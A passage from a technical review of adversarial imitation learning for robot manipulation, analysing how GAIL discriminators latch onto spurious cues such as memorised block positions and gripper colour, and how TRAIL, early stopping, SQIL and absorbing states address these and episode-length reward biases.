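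The behavioural cloning result shows that a network can still find the red cube in the more crowded image. But behavioural cloning involves no trial and error, so TRAIL's result is needed to show that reinforcement learning can also work with the crowded table. TRAIL uses the same reinforcement learning algorithm as the GAIL baselines and differs only in how its discriminator trains and when its episodes end, so the discriminator is the likely cause of the baselines' poor results.

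Two extra blocks could matter so much because they make each demonstration's starting arrangement easier to recognise. Suppose a block can start anywhere on the 35-centimetre square. With one cube, 100 demonstrations put a recorded starting position roughly every 3.5 centimetres, and a new start is typically less than 2 centimetres from one of them. A discriminator would need very fine boundaries to separate recorded starts from new ones. With three blocks, an arrangement has six coordinates, and 100 demonstrations cover that space very thinly. Even the most similar recorded arrangement will typically have each block about 7 centimetres out of place, so each demonstration is easy to recognise even at low resolution. The blue and green blocks also stay where they are unless the arm knocks them, so their positions identify the demonstration in every frame, including those in which the red cube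 is in the air.

The fingerprint is much less useful for behavioural cloning. A discriminator can label every frame of a demonstration correctly just by recognising the demonstration, because the label is the same for every frame. Behavioural cloning has to predict the expert's action, which changes from frame to frame, so recognising the demonstration isn't enough.

### Starting the agent where the expert started

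The next experiment tests directly whether the discriminator relies on memorised starting positions. In *lift distracted seeded*, each training episode starts with the blocks in positions drawn from one of the demonstrations, so the discriminator can't use the opening frames to tell the expert's episodes from the agent's. Evaluation episodes still use fresh positions, so the scores remain comparable with those on ordinary *lift distracted*.

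With this change, GAIL with early stopping did much better, even though the table was as crowded as before and the discriminator had the same architecture. Seeding makes p_E(c) equal to p_A(c) when c is the starting arrangement, so the log-ratio is zero and the cue adds nothing to the logit. Żołna and colleagues conclude that memorisation is "one major culprit" in GAIL's decline.

Seeding could also make the reinforcement learning easier, whatever the discriminator does. The agent's replay memory (the store of past experience it learns from) also holds the demonstrations, so in the seeded task the agent practises on exactly the arrangements for which that memory contains a worked solution. TRAIL solved the task without seeding, so the agent doesn't strictly need this help, but some of the improvement may still come from it.

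Seeding also does not remove every chance to memorise. The expert and the agent now share 100 starting arrangements, but a large network could still learn that the expert's hand passed to the left of the green block in the seventeenth one. The conditional ratio p_E(c|r)/p_A(c|r) describes this kind of difference, and it can differ from 1 even when the starting arrangements match perfectly. The improvement from seeding suggests that starting positions did more harm than these combinations of arrangement and movement.

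### Predictions on 25 demonstrations kept out of training

To measure memorisation without relying on the agent's score, Żołna and colleagues recorded 25 more demonstrations of *lift distracted* and did not train the discriminator on them. They then compared its average predictions on these and on the 100 training demonstrations. In the 2019 version, the discriminator of GAIL with early stopping gave nearly the maximum score to the training demonstrations and only about 0.25 to the held-out ones. TRAIL's averages for the two sets were almost identical.

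A held-out demonstration is a good stand-in for a perfect agent because it shows a competent person lifting the red cube from an arrangement outside the training set. If D is 0.25, the discriminator rates the frame as three times as likely to be the agent's as the expert's, and the reward −log(1−D) is 0.29, compared with 4.6 at a D of 0.99. An agent that learned to lift exactly as the human does would therefore earn poor rewards in most new episodes. The 0.25 is an average, so it could also come from a mixture of frames with D near 1 and frames with D near 0.

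The test also provides evidence about when the problem begins. Xu and Denil (2019), in *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, attribute GAIL's overfitting to its labels, which count even the agent's successes as negative examples. *Combating False Negatives in Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020) makes the same diagnosis and calls these episodes "false negatives". They create the pressure described earlier, which grows as the agent improves. But the discriminator that memorised the 100 demonstrations was trained with early stopping, which keeps most successful behaviour out of the agent's data, so mislabelled successes can't be the whole explanation.

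Xu and Denil treat the agent's data as an unlabelled mixture of successes and failures, and they argue that this largely eliminates the overfitting. Correcting the labels would not by itself stop a network from memorising 100 starting arrangements, since an agent that fails every time still starts from new ones. Their loss also includes a lower bound meant to limit overfitting in deep networks, which might separately help against memorisation.

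### Two extra heads on the same features

A discriminator could give the right output on early frames and still encode the block positions in its internal features, where it could use them later in the episode. The preprint tests for this with two small classifiers, or *heads*, attached to the last spatial layer of the discriminator's image network. The heads' gradients stop at that layer, so the heads measure what information the features contain without changing them.

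The first head is trained only on the first frames of episodes, to classify them as expert or agent. For the second, Żołna and colleagues randomly split the demonstrations into two equal groups and train the head to predict which group a frame comes from. Because the split is random, the head can exceed 50% accuracy only if the features make individual demonstrations recognisable.

Both heads were more accurate on the features of GAIL with early stopping than on TRAIL's. This comparison matters more than how far either method is from 50%, because any useful discriminator needs the red cube's position, which also helps the heads identify a demonstration and keeps their accuracy above chance.

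The random-label head is the more independent evidence of the two. TRAIL's constraint trains the discriminator to give no information about who recorded the early frames, and the discriminator's own accuracy on first frames was 50% under TRAIL. Low accuracy on nearly the same question therefore mainly confirms that the training worked. TRAIL makes no use of the random groups, so a drop in accuracy there suggests that the features hold less information about individual recordings.

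### A reward of 1 for the expert and 0 for the agent

The fixed-reward test is the "oracle" experiment mentioned earlier. The 2019 preprint uses it to test whether a learned discriminator is necessary, while the later version presents it as the limiting case of a perfectly exploited cue. In both versions, the agents did about half as well as TRAIL on plain lifting and hardly lifted at all with distractors.

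Such a reward can teach the agent only through the demonstrations in its memory. *SQIL* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2019) uses the same scheme as an imitation method. It fills the agent's replay memory with demonstrations at a fixed reward of 1, adds the agent's own experience at a fixed reward of 0, and trains on equal amounts of both. On a car-racing game played from images, the SQIL agent averaged 704 points, the same as the expert, while GAIL with the same reinforcement learning algorithm averaged −66. When the car started at right angles to the track, which never happened in the demonstrations, the SQIL agent still averaged 375, against −45 for behavioural cloning.

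The method works because an off-policy algorithm can learn from experience that its own policy didn't produce. If a demonstration gives a reward of 1 per step and could continue forever, its states are worth up to 1/(1−0.99) = 100 at a discount factor of 0.99. A state from which the agent can reach the demonstrated path in 20 unrewarded steps is worth about 0.99²⁰ × 100, or 82. The agent therefore favours actions that lead there, even though it will never collect the reward itself.

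There is also a close link to the discriminator. Suppose that state s and action a occur with density p_E(s,a) in the demonstrations and p_A(s,a) in the agent's experience, and that training draws equally on the two. The average reward attached to that pair is then

$$\frac{p_E(s,a)\cdot 1+p_A(s,a)\cdot 0}{p_E(s,a)+p_A(s,a)}=\frac{p_E(s,a)}{p_E(s,a)+p_A(s,a)}$$

which is the output of an ideal discriminator that receives states and actions. By fitting the value network to ones and zeros, the algorithm performs the classification implicitly. As the agent comes to behave like the expert, this average falls towards one half. Reddy and colleagues describe the same decay and note that balanced sampling stops it from going to zero.

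This suggests an explanation for the collapse with distractors, although Żołna and colleagues don't test it. On *lift alone*, the agent's starts lie close to recorded ones, so the value network generalises from the high values of the demonstrations to the agent's own situations. With three blocks on the table, the value network can recognise the demonstrations by their arrangements, as a discriminator can, and give high values to those arrangements and values near zero to all others, whatever the arm is doing. Removing the discriminator doesn't remove the shortcut if the value network receives the same images and has to fit the same labels.

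The test also gives a baseline for judging the other scores. On *lift alone*, an agent with demonstrations in its memory can get about half of TRAIL's score from a reward that ignores its behaviour, so a moderate GAIL score on that task is weak evidence that the discriminator has learned anything about lifting. On *lift distracted*, the baseline is under 5, so the 30 points scored by GAIL with early stopping probably reflect some useful reward.

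### Why a general penalty can't single out the red cube

Regularisation is the usual remedy for overfitting, and the preprint reports experiments with several forms of it. One was *spectral normalisation*, which divides each layer's weights by their largest singular value to limit how fast the discriminator's output can change as the image changes. Spectral normalisation performed slightly better than plain GAIL but still failed when there were distractors.

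If a discriminator responds only to the red cube, swapping its first-layer weights for the red and blue colour channels makes it respond to the blue block instead. (The exchange isn't perfect in a real image, because the background has colours too.) The new network has the same number of parameters, the same weight sizes and the same singular values, so a weight penalty or spectral normalisation has the same effect on both networks. An information bottleneck, which limits how much information about the image reaches the classifier, can't distinguish them either, because the position of each block takes the same number of bits to describe. A penalty strong enough to hide the blue block from the discriminator would also hide the red cube.

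Still, regularisation isn't useless against memorisation. A rule such as "the red cube is high above the table" is simpler than a list of 100 arrangements, so a limit on complexity can rule out the list and leave the rule. The results for small discriminators fit this. A tiny discriminator on random features did reasonably well on *lift distracted*. When Żołna and colleagues added early stopping, it did better than behavioural cloning, which no other method except TRAIL managed. It scored clearly below TRAIL, however, and still tended to overfit. (Elsewhere the preprint says that all baselines failed on this task, which is hard to square with its description of the random features.)

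With features borrowed from the critic, the agent's value network, the agent performed worse than behavioural cloning. The feedback loop described earlier for brightness may be responsible, with the positions of the blue and green blocks taking the place of brightness. Random features don't change during training, so this loop can't form with them.

### Checks that need no true reward

People who use adversarial imitation on a new task usually have no score, because a reliable score would remove much of the reason for learning a reward. Without one, they can't compare learning curves with and without distractors, or against the fixed-reward floor. They can still use seeded starts, but on a real table someone has to put every block back by hand, and they still need a way to count successes to judge the improvement.

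The held-out test needs only more demonstrations, or some set aside from the original collection. A large gap between the discriminator's predictions on training and held-out demonstrations is good evidence of memorisation. The discriminator may still rely on other spurious cues when the gap is small, because any systematic difference between the training demonstrations and the agent's episodes, such as the gripper's colour, is also present in the held-out demonstrations.

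A reward model's predictions on early frames can reveal whether it relies on that kind of cue. *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience* (2020), which adapts TRAIL to learning from a fixed collection of recordings, compares the model's average prediction over the first ten steps of expert and unlabelled episodes. Hardly any of the task has happened by then, so a higher average for the expert episodes indicates overfitting. The method applies a corrective loss only while that average is higher. The comparison works equally well as a diagnostic without the corrective loss.

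The two checks are more informative together. If early frames from the training demonstrations score high but those from held-out demonstrations score as low as the agent's, the discriminator has memorised its training set. If early frames from both sets of demonstrations score high and the agent's score low, the demonstration recordings probably differ systematically from the agent's.

Checking only early frames misses any cue that appears later, such as the way an operator holds the elbow during a grasp. It can also raise a false alarm, because ten frames at ten steps per second cover one second, which is long enough for a human operator to hesitate while the agent is already moving. Comparing only the first frame avoids most of this problem but gives a noisier average.

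The random-label head requires no new recordings, but its accuracy is hard to interpret on its own because the position of the target object already raises it above 50%. It is most useful for comparing two discriminators trained on the same demonstrations, for example before and after a change in regularisation.

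## Task-relevant adversarial imitation: training the discriminator to ignore chosen frames

A discriminator that can separate expert from agent in the first second of an episode is almost certainly using a spurious cue, because neither of them has started the task. This makes early frames useful for training as well as for diagnosis. Żołna and colleagues built their method, task-relevant adversarial imitation learning (TRAIL), on this idea. (Another method has the same acronym. Yang, Levine and Nachum, in *TRAIL*, address a different problem, which is how to use large amounts of suboptimal recordings when expert ones are scarce.)

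TRAIL adds two collections of frames, the *constraining sets* I_E from the expert and I_A from the agent. Unlike the remedies tried on block stacking, it doesn't change the discriminator's input or size. Someone has to choose the frames so that only spurious features distinguish the two sets, but doesn't have to list those features in advance. On these frames, p_E(r) equals p_A(r) in the earlier log-ratio, so the ideal logit consists of the cue term alone. If the discriminator tells the two sets apart better than chance, training pushes it to stop using whatever features let it do so.

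### The constraint, the loss and the switch

Let G(s_E, s_A) be the GAIL objective from earlier, summed over a batch of expert frames s_E and an equal number of agent frames s_A. Each expert frame contributes log D and each agent frame log(1−D).

The discriminator's accuracy on the constraining sets is the average of two fractions, the share of frames in I_E with D ≥ ½ and the share of frames in I_A with D < ½. The problem that TRAIL tries to solve is then

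$$\max_D\; G(s_E,s_A)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \text{accuracy}(I_E,I_A)\le\tfrac12$$

Accuracy only changes when a frame crosses D = ½, so it has no useful gradient. In practice, each update draws an ordinary batch and a second batch ŝ_E, ŝ_A from the constraining sets, measures accuracy on the second, and maximises

$$G(s_E,s_A)-\mathbf 1\big[\text{accuracy}(\hat s_E,\hat s_A)\ge\tfrac12\big]\;G(\hat s_E,\hat s_A)$$

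The bracket is a switch, equal to 1 when accuracy is at least one half and 0 otherwise.

Here is a small constraining batch with invented numbers. The last column shows in which direction and how strongly the subtracted term pushes each frame's logit.

| Early frame | D | Correct? | Push on the logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.8 | yes | down, 0.2 |
| Expert | 0.6 | yes | down, 0.4 |
| Agent | 0.3 | yes | up, 0.3 |
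| Agent | 0.6 | no | up, 0.6 |

The discriminator classifies three of the four frames correctly, so accuracy is 0.75 and the switch is on. For these frames G is log 0.8 + log 0.6 + log 0.7 + log 0.4, or −2.01. If the ordinary batch has D values of 0.9 and 0.8 on its expert frames and 0.3 and 0.2 on its agent frames, its G is −0.91, and the quantity to maximise is −0.91 + 2.01 = 1.10. Suppose that a few updates later the four early frames have D values of 0.45, 0.55, 0.52 and 0.61. Only the second is correct, so accuracy is 0.25 and the subtracted term disappears until accuracy returns to one half.

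Accuracy on the early frames will tend to climb back, because ordinary batches also contain early frames, with the usual labels. In a 200-frame episode, the first ten frames make up 5% of an ordinary batch but all of a constraining batch, so while the constraint is on, it pushes accuracy down about 20 times as strongly as ordinary training pushes it up. Early stopping shortens the agent's episodes, which narrows this gap for the agent's frames. Accuracy should therefore hover around chance, which fits the 50% reported earlier for first frames.

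Without the switch, the method would fail badly. G is a sum of logarithms of probabilities, so the ordinary term can never exceed zero, but the subtracted term has no upper limit. Lowering D on an expert's early frame to 0.01 adds 4.6 to the objective, and lowering it to 0.0001 adds 9.2. Training would soon mostly push the discriminator to misclassify early frames. A discriminator that always mislabels images from the dark camera relies on brightness as much as one that always labels them correctly, so its rewards are no more useful.

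Even with the switch, the penalty can push D away from one half, the value an uninformed discriminator should output. Suppose the expert's and agent's early frames are indistinguishable and D is 0.9 on all of them. The expert's frames count as correct and the agent's as wrong, so accuracy is exactly one half and the penalty stays on. It pushes the expert frames' logits down with strength 0.1 and the agent frames' logits up with strength 0.9. Because the frames look the same, the net push is upwards. Starting from D = 0.1, the net push is downwards. A very high D on opening frames would reward the agent for staying where it started. Żołna and colleagues report no such problem, and the early frames in ordinary batches pull D weakly back towards one half.

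The offline version of TRAIL, in *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience*, switches the penalty on or off by comparing average predictions, as described earlier. With D = 0.9 everywhere, the averages are equal, so the penalty is off. In the paper's experiments, the two switches worked similarly well, so the oddity probably matters little in practice.

### Early frames or a random policy

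The cleaner way to build constraining sets is to run the same random policy in the expert's setting and in the agent's. Because the policy is identical, any difference between the two sets of images must come from the settings. But this requires access to the expert's setting, which may no longer exist. For example, if the gripper has been scratched since the demonstrations, it's too late to record random behaviour with the gripper in its original condition.

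Early frames avoid that difficulty because every demonstration already contains them, but they fit the definition slightly less well. A human operator and a half-trained agent don't move identically even in the first second, so p_E(r) and p_A(r) are only roughly equal.

Żołna and colleagues compared the two constructions on their hardest version of block lifting, which combined a recoloured gripper with the two unused blocks. They found no clear difference. They made early frames the default because these need no extra data.

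The result is a little surprising if the random policy started from fresh block arrangements. In the distractor experiments, the cue was the memorised arrangement of blocks in each of the 100 demonstrations. Fresh random runs wouldn't contain those arrangements, so a discriminator could still use them to recognise the demonstrations while doing no better than chance on the constraining sets. Early frames from the demonstrations, by contrast, contain exactly the arrangements it should ignore. Perhaps the random runs started from the recorded positions, which the description of the experiment doesn't specify. Or perhaps, on that task, the agent mostly needed the discriminator to ignore the gripper's colour.

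Using anywhere from 1 to 20 early frames worked well on two tasks, putting a block in a box and stacking a banana, and performance degraded gradually beyond 20. Żołna and colleagues used 10 for every task. The upper limit makes sense because later frames show the expert already reaching for the object, so the penalty trains the discriminator to ignore reaching. Those two tasks used the Jaco arm, which the policy controls 20 times a second, so 20 frames last one second. The policy controls the Sawyer arm 10 times a second, so the default 10 frames also last one second. If time matters more than frame count, the default for the Sawyer is therefore at the upper end of the range that worked well.

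More interestingly, a single frame per episode is enough. A first frame contains the gripper's colour, the lighting and the position of every block, but no movement, so removing such static cues seems to account for most of the benefit on these two tasks.

### Stopping the agent before it succeeds

The second part of TRAIL, *actor early stopping*, ends the training episode and starts a new one before many successful frames accumulate. This keeps most of the false negatives described earlier out of the discriminator's data.

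Suppose the cube is in the air in half of the expert's frames. If the agent becomes equally good and its episodes run to the end, the cube is also in the air in half of its frames, and the ideal logit for "cube in the air" is log(0.5/0.5), or 0. If early stopping keeps the agent's share down to 5%, the logit stays at log(0.5/0.05), or about 2.3. Lifting therefore remains more common in the expert's frames than in the agent's, and the agent keeps earning reward for it.

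This gives up GAIL's original aim. The discriminator's data no longer represent what the agent would do if left alone, so the two distributions never match and D never settles at one half. The change is still worthwhile if the goal is to lift the cube.

The agent receives no task reward that would signal success, so Żołna and colleagues use the discriminator's score to decide when to end an episode. They restart an episode once the score has stayed above its running median for 10 consecutive steps, or half a second on the Jaco arm. A successful lift should raise the score and keep it high long enough to trigger the restart.

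A steadily rising score also exceeds its own running median at every step, so the rule can end an episode during a smooth approach to the cube, well before any lift. This probably corrects itself, because as approach frames accumulate in the agent's data, the discriminator stops scoring them highly and later episodes run further before the rule applies. The stopping point would therefore move later as the agent learns, unlike a fixed limit.

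The ablation compared three stopping rules on lifting, placing a block in a box, and stacking, with the Jaco arm and without constraining sets:

- stopping after a fixed 50 steps, or 2.5 seconds
- the adaptive rule
- the same 10-step patience applied to the true task reward

Stopping based on the true reward clearly worked best, but a discriminator is hardly needed when the true reward is available. The adaptive rule reached human performance on all three tasks. A fixed limit worked very well after tuning, but no single value suited every task, and results on stacking depended heavily on the value chosen.

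*Combating False Negatives in Adversarial Imitation Learning* provides better evidence that successes in the agent's data cause the problem. The experiments use BabyAI, a small grid world in which an agent follows instructions such as "go to the yellow key". The diagnostic, *oracle filtering*, uses the true reward only to remove successful agent episodes from the discriminator's data. Plain GAIL solved none of the four levels. Filtering cut the practice needed by at least a factor of ten.

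Filtering is a cleaner intervention than early stopping because it changes only what the discriminator trains on, while early stopping also changes what the agent practises. If episodes end half a second after a lift, the agent gets very little practice at holding the cube up, even though the scoring counts every step the cube is in the air. The demonstrations in the replay memory presumably make up for this, because they show a person holding the cube.

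### Results on four tasks, and with a dark gripper

Żołna and colleagues tested TRAIL on four tasks with no deliberately added cues. The Sawyer arm had to lift a block and stack two blocks, and the Jaco arm had to stack a banana and insert a block.

TRAIL reached the expert's level on all four. Plain GAIL failed. Behavioural cloning partly solved lifting and none of the others. GAIL with early stopping, which differs from TRAIL only in having no constraining sets, did worse than TRAIL and failed completely at insertion. (They write that it was worse on every task, but its best early score on lifting was slightly higher than TRAIL's, so the advantage is only convincing on the harder tasks.)

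The comparison also included an agent that received the true task reward, one point per step of success, and had the demonstrations in its replay memory. It solved only lifting. An agent that never stacks the blocks never receives the reward for stacking, so it learns little from its own attempts. A discriminator gives graded scores to partial progress, which helps a lot on a long task if the scores reflect progress.

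The next experiment added a systematic difference by using a light gripper in the demonstrations and a dark one in the agent's training. GAIL with early stopping got worse at lifting, even with random distortions of the brightness, contrast and saturation of every image and a 100-step limit that appears tuned. TRAIL solved the task and scored better than the human expert by lifting sooner, since faster lifts score higher.

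Gripper colour is an easy case for the constraint because it is visible from the first frame, stays the same throughout, and has no bearing on whether the cube is in the air. If the constraint prevents the discriminator from using colour on the first frame, the discriminator is unlikely to use it on later frames.

In the combined test, with a dark gripper and unused blocks, TRAIL took longer to overtake behavioural cloning, which the change of gripper didn't affect. Both versions of TRAIL eventually overtook it, while GAIL never improved appreciably. The combination matters because a remedy for memorisation could easily fail on a constant colour difference, and vice versa, whereas early frames reveal both problems.

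TRAIL also relies on random image distortions. On the table with distractors, its best early score fell from about 180 to about 10 when Żołna and colleagues turned them off. They also tried gradient reversal, a way of removing information about the images' source from a network's features, but found that it did not adequately prevent spurious associations on their tasks.

### What the early frames leave out

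The discriminator can still use the red cube's position under the penalty, even though the early frames show the cube as well as the blue and green blocks. The penalty applies to the discriminator's output, and a rule such as "expert if the cube is high above the table" satisfies the constraint because it gives the same output on every early frame. The discriminator can't, however, predict the label from where the cube starts.

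The argument fails when a task has no recognisable period before the desired behaviour begins. If a walking robot has to stand upright and starts upright, its first frames already show the desired behaviour, and the constraint trains the discriminator to score standing the same for the agent and the expert. If the agent sometimes starts on the floor and the expert never does, the difference is relevant to the task, but the penalty discourages the discriminator from using it. Żołna and colleagues accept that suitable sets may be impossible to construct for some tasks, for example when the differences between the data sets change over time.

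Cues that appear later are a bigger problem, as they were for the early-frame check. The constraint does not stop the discriminator from using the operator's raised elbow, or a scratch on the underside of the gripper that is visible only when the wrist turns.

Training the discriminator to ignore early frames can also fail to remove a cue that is visible from the start. Suppose the discriminator's score is the sum of f(r) for the task and g(c) for the gripper's colour. Forgetting g on early frames then removes it everywhere, because the same g is added throughout the episode. But a network can also learn a conditional rule, such as "if the cube is in the air, check the colour of the gripper". The cube is never in the air in early frames, so this rule passes the accuracy test. The matching predictions on training and held-out demonstrations, reported earlier, suggest that this didn't happen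 much with memorised block positions. But comparing those predictions doesn't detect the use of gripper colour, so it can't rule out a conditional rule based on it.

To choose frames for TRAIL, someone has to know when nothing relevant to the task is happening. That is usually much easier than knowing which features matter, which masking the arm required in the 2018 stacking work. The first second is a decent choice for most tabletop tasks, but not for catching a ball.

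When a task comes with written instructions, the discriminator can be trained without choosing frames. *Combating False Negatives* describes *fake conditioning*, which trains a discriminator to judge whether an episode fits its instruction. The positive examples are expert episodes with their own instructions. In one version, the negative examples are the same expert episodes paired with instructions from other episodes. Both classes then come from the same recordings, with the same camera and gripper, so cues that reveal who recorded an episode don't help the discriminator tell the classes apart.

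Fake conditioning creates its own shortcut. If the instruction mentions a yellow key and the room has none, the discriminator can identify the fake from the first observation without using the behaviour. The discriminator also never trains on the agent's episodes, so the agent may find behaviour that fools it. The method adds more discriminators to address both problems, and its agents approached a 100% success rate on levels where plain GAIL failed, but it doesn't help a robot that has only one task.

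### Do partial constraining sets always help?

Żołna and colleagues argue that including the constraining sets improves performance even when they miss some kinds of irrelevant cues, and that TRAIL therefore beats GAIL whenever the designer knows anything about what is irrelevant.

This is too strong as a general claim. Suppose two cues that the agent can't change each add −6 to the logit on agent frames, and the relevant term is 2 for an agent that is doing well. The logit is then −10, and the reward −log(1−D) is about 0.00005. Constraining one cue raises the logit to −4 and the reward to 0.018, which is about 400 times as much but still less than a hundredth of the 2.13 the agent would earn with neither cue. Whether the improvement would be noticeable in a learning curve depends on the reinforcement learning algorithm. Removing the easier cue may also lead the discriminator to learn the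 next one more thoroughly, as the work on gradient starvation would predict.

The experiments also did not test the claim directly. Żołna and colleagues deliberately added two cues, gripper colour and unused blocks, and early frames contain both. A direct test would use the combined task with constraining frames that contain only one of them, for example frames recorded with the unused blocks taken off the table. TRAIL did well on all four ordinary tasks, which gives the claim some indirect support, because a human operator's style surely differed from the agent's in ways that the first ten frames don't show.

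*Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience*, the offline follow-up, has results that count against the claim. It learns a reward from a fixed store of recordings instead of letting the agent practise. For each of four Jaco tasks, the store holds 8,000 simulated episodes, about a quarter of them successful. A random sixteenth of the successful episodes serve as demonstrations, and the rest of the store serves as unlabelled data. The reward model learns to tell the demonstrations from the unlabelled data, and an offline reinforcement learning algorithm then trains the policy, using the model's predictions as rewards.

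The experiments compared three reward models, all trained with random image distortions and on only half of the unlabelled data to limit overfitting. One used only these measures, one added TRAIL's penalty on the first ten frames, and one added positive-unlabelled (PU) learning, the remedy that Xu and Denil proposed. PU learning estimates the loss on true failures by subtracting the expected contribution of successes from the loss on all unlabelled data. The table gives average scores out of 400 over three runs. It also includes results for the true rewards and for fixed rewards of 1 for demonstrations and 0 for everything else.

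| Task | General protection only | With TRAIL | With PU learning | Fixed 1 and 0 | True rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box | 303 ± 5 | 295 ± 8 | 305 ± 3 | 302 ± 6 | 325 ± 4 |
| Insertion | 241 ± 4 | 266 ± 3 | 260 ± 3 | 100 ± 4 | 302 ± 12 |
| Slide | 173 ± 13 | 224 ± 19 | 214 ± 13 | 58 ± 10 | 312 ± 9 |
| Stack banana | 232 ± 8 | 178 ± 25 | 257 ± 7 | 208 ± 5 | 300 ± 3 |

The box task is uninformative because even an agent trained with fixed rewards scores 302. On insertion and sliding, TRAIL's penalty raised the scores by 25 and 51 points, and TRAIL did about as well as PU learning. On banana stacking, the penalty lowered the score by 54 points and left the agent below the one with fixed rewards. There were only three runs, and TRAIL's scores varied widely on this task, but a drop this large is hard to dismiss as noise. PU learning never did worse than general protection alone, and the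 paper makes it the default.

TRAIL had fewer spurious cues to remove in this setting. Demonstrations and unlabelled episodes came from the same store, with the same simulated robot and cameras, so no recoloured gripper distinguished them, and the main remaining shortcut was memorisation. Banana stacking also had the most demonstrations, 298 against 161 to 189 for the other tasks, which should make memorisation harder and the penalty less necessary. That might explain why the penalty didn't help, but not why it hurt, particularly as TRAIL with live practice had reached the expert's level on a task of the same name.

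So partial sets often help but can do harm. A sensible precaution is to train with and without the penalty and compare the results, although without a task reward someone will have to watch the robot and count successes.

### Later work

The offline study is the clearest later use of TRAIL, but it isn't an independent check, because Żołna is its first author and several of the original team took part. No replication by a separate group has come to light, nor has any new application from 2025 or 2026. The evidence for TRAIL therefore comes almost entirely from simulated arms in one laboratory's software, on tasks its inventors chose.

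*SeMAIL* (2023), a later method for handling distracting images, identifies irrelevant features by whether the agent's actions affect them, whereas TRAIL relies on when they appear. SeMAIL learns one model of the task-relevant part of the scene and another of the rest, and the second model does not receive the agent's actions. Its tests include five simulated locomotion tasks with videos of cars driving as the background.

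The two approaches should fail on different cues. Passing traffic doesn't depend on the robot's actions, so a model without actions can model it. A dark gripper moves whenever the arm moves, so predicting where it appears requires the actions, and its colour could easily end up in the task-relevant model. The dark gripper is already visible in the early frames that TRAIL uses. TRAIL would have more trouble with background traffic that changes during the episode, because the first ten frames contain only a small sample of it.

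Work on GAIL in 2026 still relies partly on controlling the discriminator's overall accuracy, as in the *KlaskTron-IL* freezing rule mentioned earlier. TRAIL's switch also depends on accuracy, but on frames where a good discriminator should do no better than chance. High accuracy over whole episodes could just mean that the agent is playing badly, in which case the discriminator is working correctly and freezing it throws away useful training.

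## Episode endings, speed and action size as cues

The first second of an episode contains little information about timing, so TRAIL's early frames hardly show whether one operator works faster than another, pauses to think or stops recording sooner. Timing causes two separate problems that people often confuse. If episodes can end early, the sign of the reward alone can favour long or short episodes, whatever the discriminator has learned. The discriminator can also recognise the expert by when recordings stop, how fast the demonstrator moves or how large the actions are.

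### A reward that pays for time

The reward −log(1−D) is never negative, and the reward log D is never positive. Most training code stops adding up rewards when an episode ends, which is equivalent to giving zero reward for every later step. Each extra step before the end therefore adds to the total under −log(1−D) and subtracts from it under log D. The table shows undiscounted totals for two tasks, with invented values of D.

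| Task and behaviour | Steps | D | Total of −log(1−D) | Total of log D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching: touches the target promptly | 20 | 0.9 | 46 | −2 |
| Reaching: dawdles beside the target | 200 | 0.3 | 71 | −241 |
| Walking: stays upright | 200 | 0.9 | 461 | −21 |
| Walking: falls at once | 5 | 0.3 | 2 | −6 |

The reward −log(1−D) is always positive, so an agent that delays collects more total reward than one that reaches the target and ends the episode, even though the discriminator gives each frame of delay a poor score. The reward log D has the opposite problem. It is always negative, so an agent that ends the episode early by falling over receives less total penalty than one that walks well.

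Even an ideal discriminator can reward a detour more than the expert's direct route. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which the expert moves from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal, while the agent steps back to state 1 once before finishing. The move from 1 to 2 makes up half of both data sets, so the discriminator's output, D, is 1/2. The final move makes up half of the expert's steps and a quarter of the agent's, so D is 2/3. The backward step never occurs in the expert's data, so D is 0 and the step earns no reward. With a reward of −ln(1 − D) and a discount factor of 0.99, the direct route earns 1.78 and the detour 2.44.

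They also fixed the discriminator's output at 0.5 for every input and trained an agent on Hopper, a one-legged robot. Without any demonstrations, the agent scored around 1000, which is about a third of the expert's score and better than behavioural cloning. Hopper episodes end when the robot falls, so a constant positive reward is enough to teach it to stay up.

The raw logit can be positive or negative, but using it as a reward can still favor short episodes. Early in training, the discriminator easily distinguishes the agent from the expert, so most logits are negative, and Kostrikov and colleagues note that agents then commonly learn to finish early. A visual cue that the agent can't control could keep the logit negative throughout training. In the earlier example of the darker camera, a good agent gets −4 per step, for a total of −800 over 200 steps, while an agent that gets −6 per step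 but falls after five steps totals only −30.

### Giving the ending its own reward

Discriminator-Actor-Critic (DAC) drops the assumption that the time after an ending is worth zero. When an episode ends, the method adds an artificial *absorbing state*, which the agent can never leave. Its input is a flag set to one, with zeros everywhere else. The discriminator trains on absorbing states from both the expert's and the agent's episodes and scores them like any other state. With r_abs as the resulting reward, the return from the last real step becomes

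$$R_T=r(s_T,a_T)+\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,r_{\text{abs}}$$

where γ is the discount factor. (In practice DAC lets the value network learn this sum, because plugging in the formula was much less stable.)

In the reaching task, suppose the absorbing state is equally common in both data sets, so that D is 0.5 there and −log(1−D) is 0.69. An agent that reaches the target promptly spends the other 180 of its 200 steps in the absorbing state. Those steps now add 125 to its reward, for a total of 171, while dawdling still earns 71. In the walking task the expert never falls, so D at the absorbing state might be 0.01. Under log D, the 195 steps after a fall then reduce the total reward by about 900, so the agent no longer gains by falling.

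Kostrikov and colleagues tested the correction on a simulated Kuka arm that had to reach a block, or push one block next to another, as quickly as possible. The demonstrations came from people in virtual-reality headsets. With 600 demonstrations, the agent with the reward −log(1−D) and no absorbing states failed completely, while DAC learned quickly.

*What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues, 2021) provides much broader evidence, from more than 500,000 agents trained with varied settings. Five of the ten tasks had episodes that end early on failure. On these tasks, −log(1−D) did much better than the other rewards without absorbing states, as one would expect if much of its advantage came from its sign. Adding absorbing states removed this advantage.

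However, the absorbing state looks the same no matter how the episode ended, so the discriminator can't use it to tell a good ending from a bad one. Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020) tested this in small grid worlds in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*. In the first two tasks below, only success ends the episode. In the other three, a mistake such as opening the wrong door can also end it. The table gives success rates over three runs.

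| Reward | Empty room | Door and key | Go to red door | Red door, then blue | Avoid lava |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1−D) | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Constant log 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.00 | 0.65 |
| log D | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
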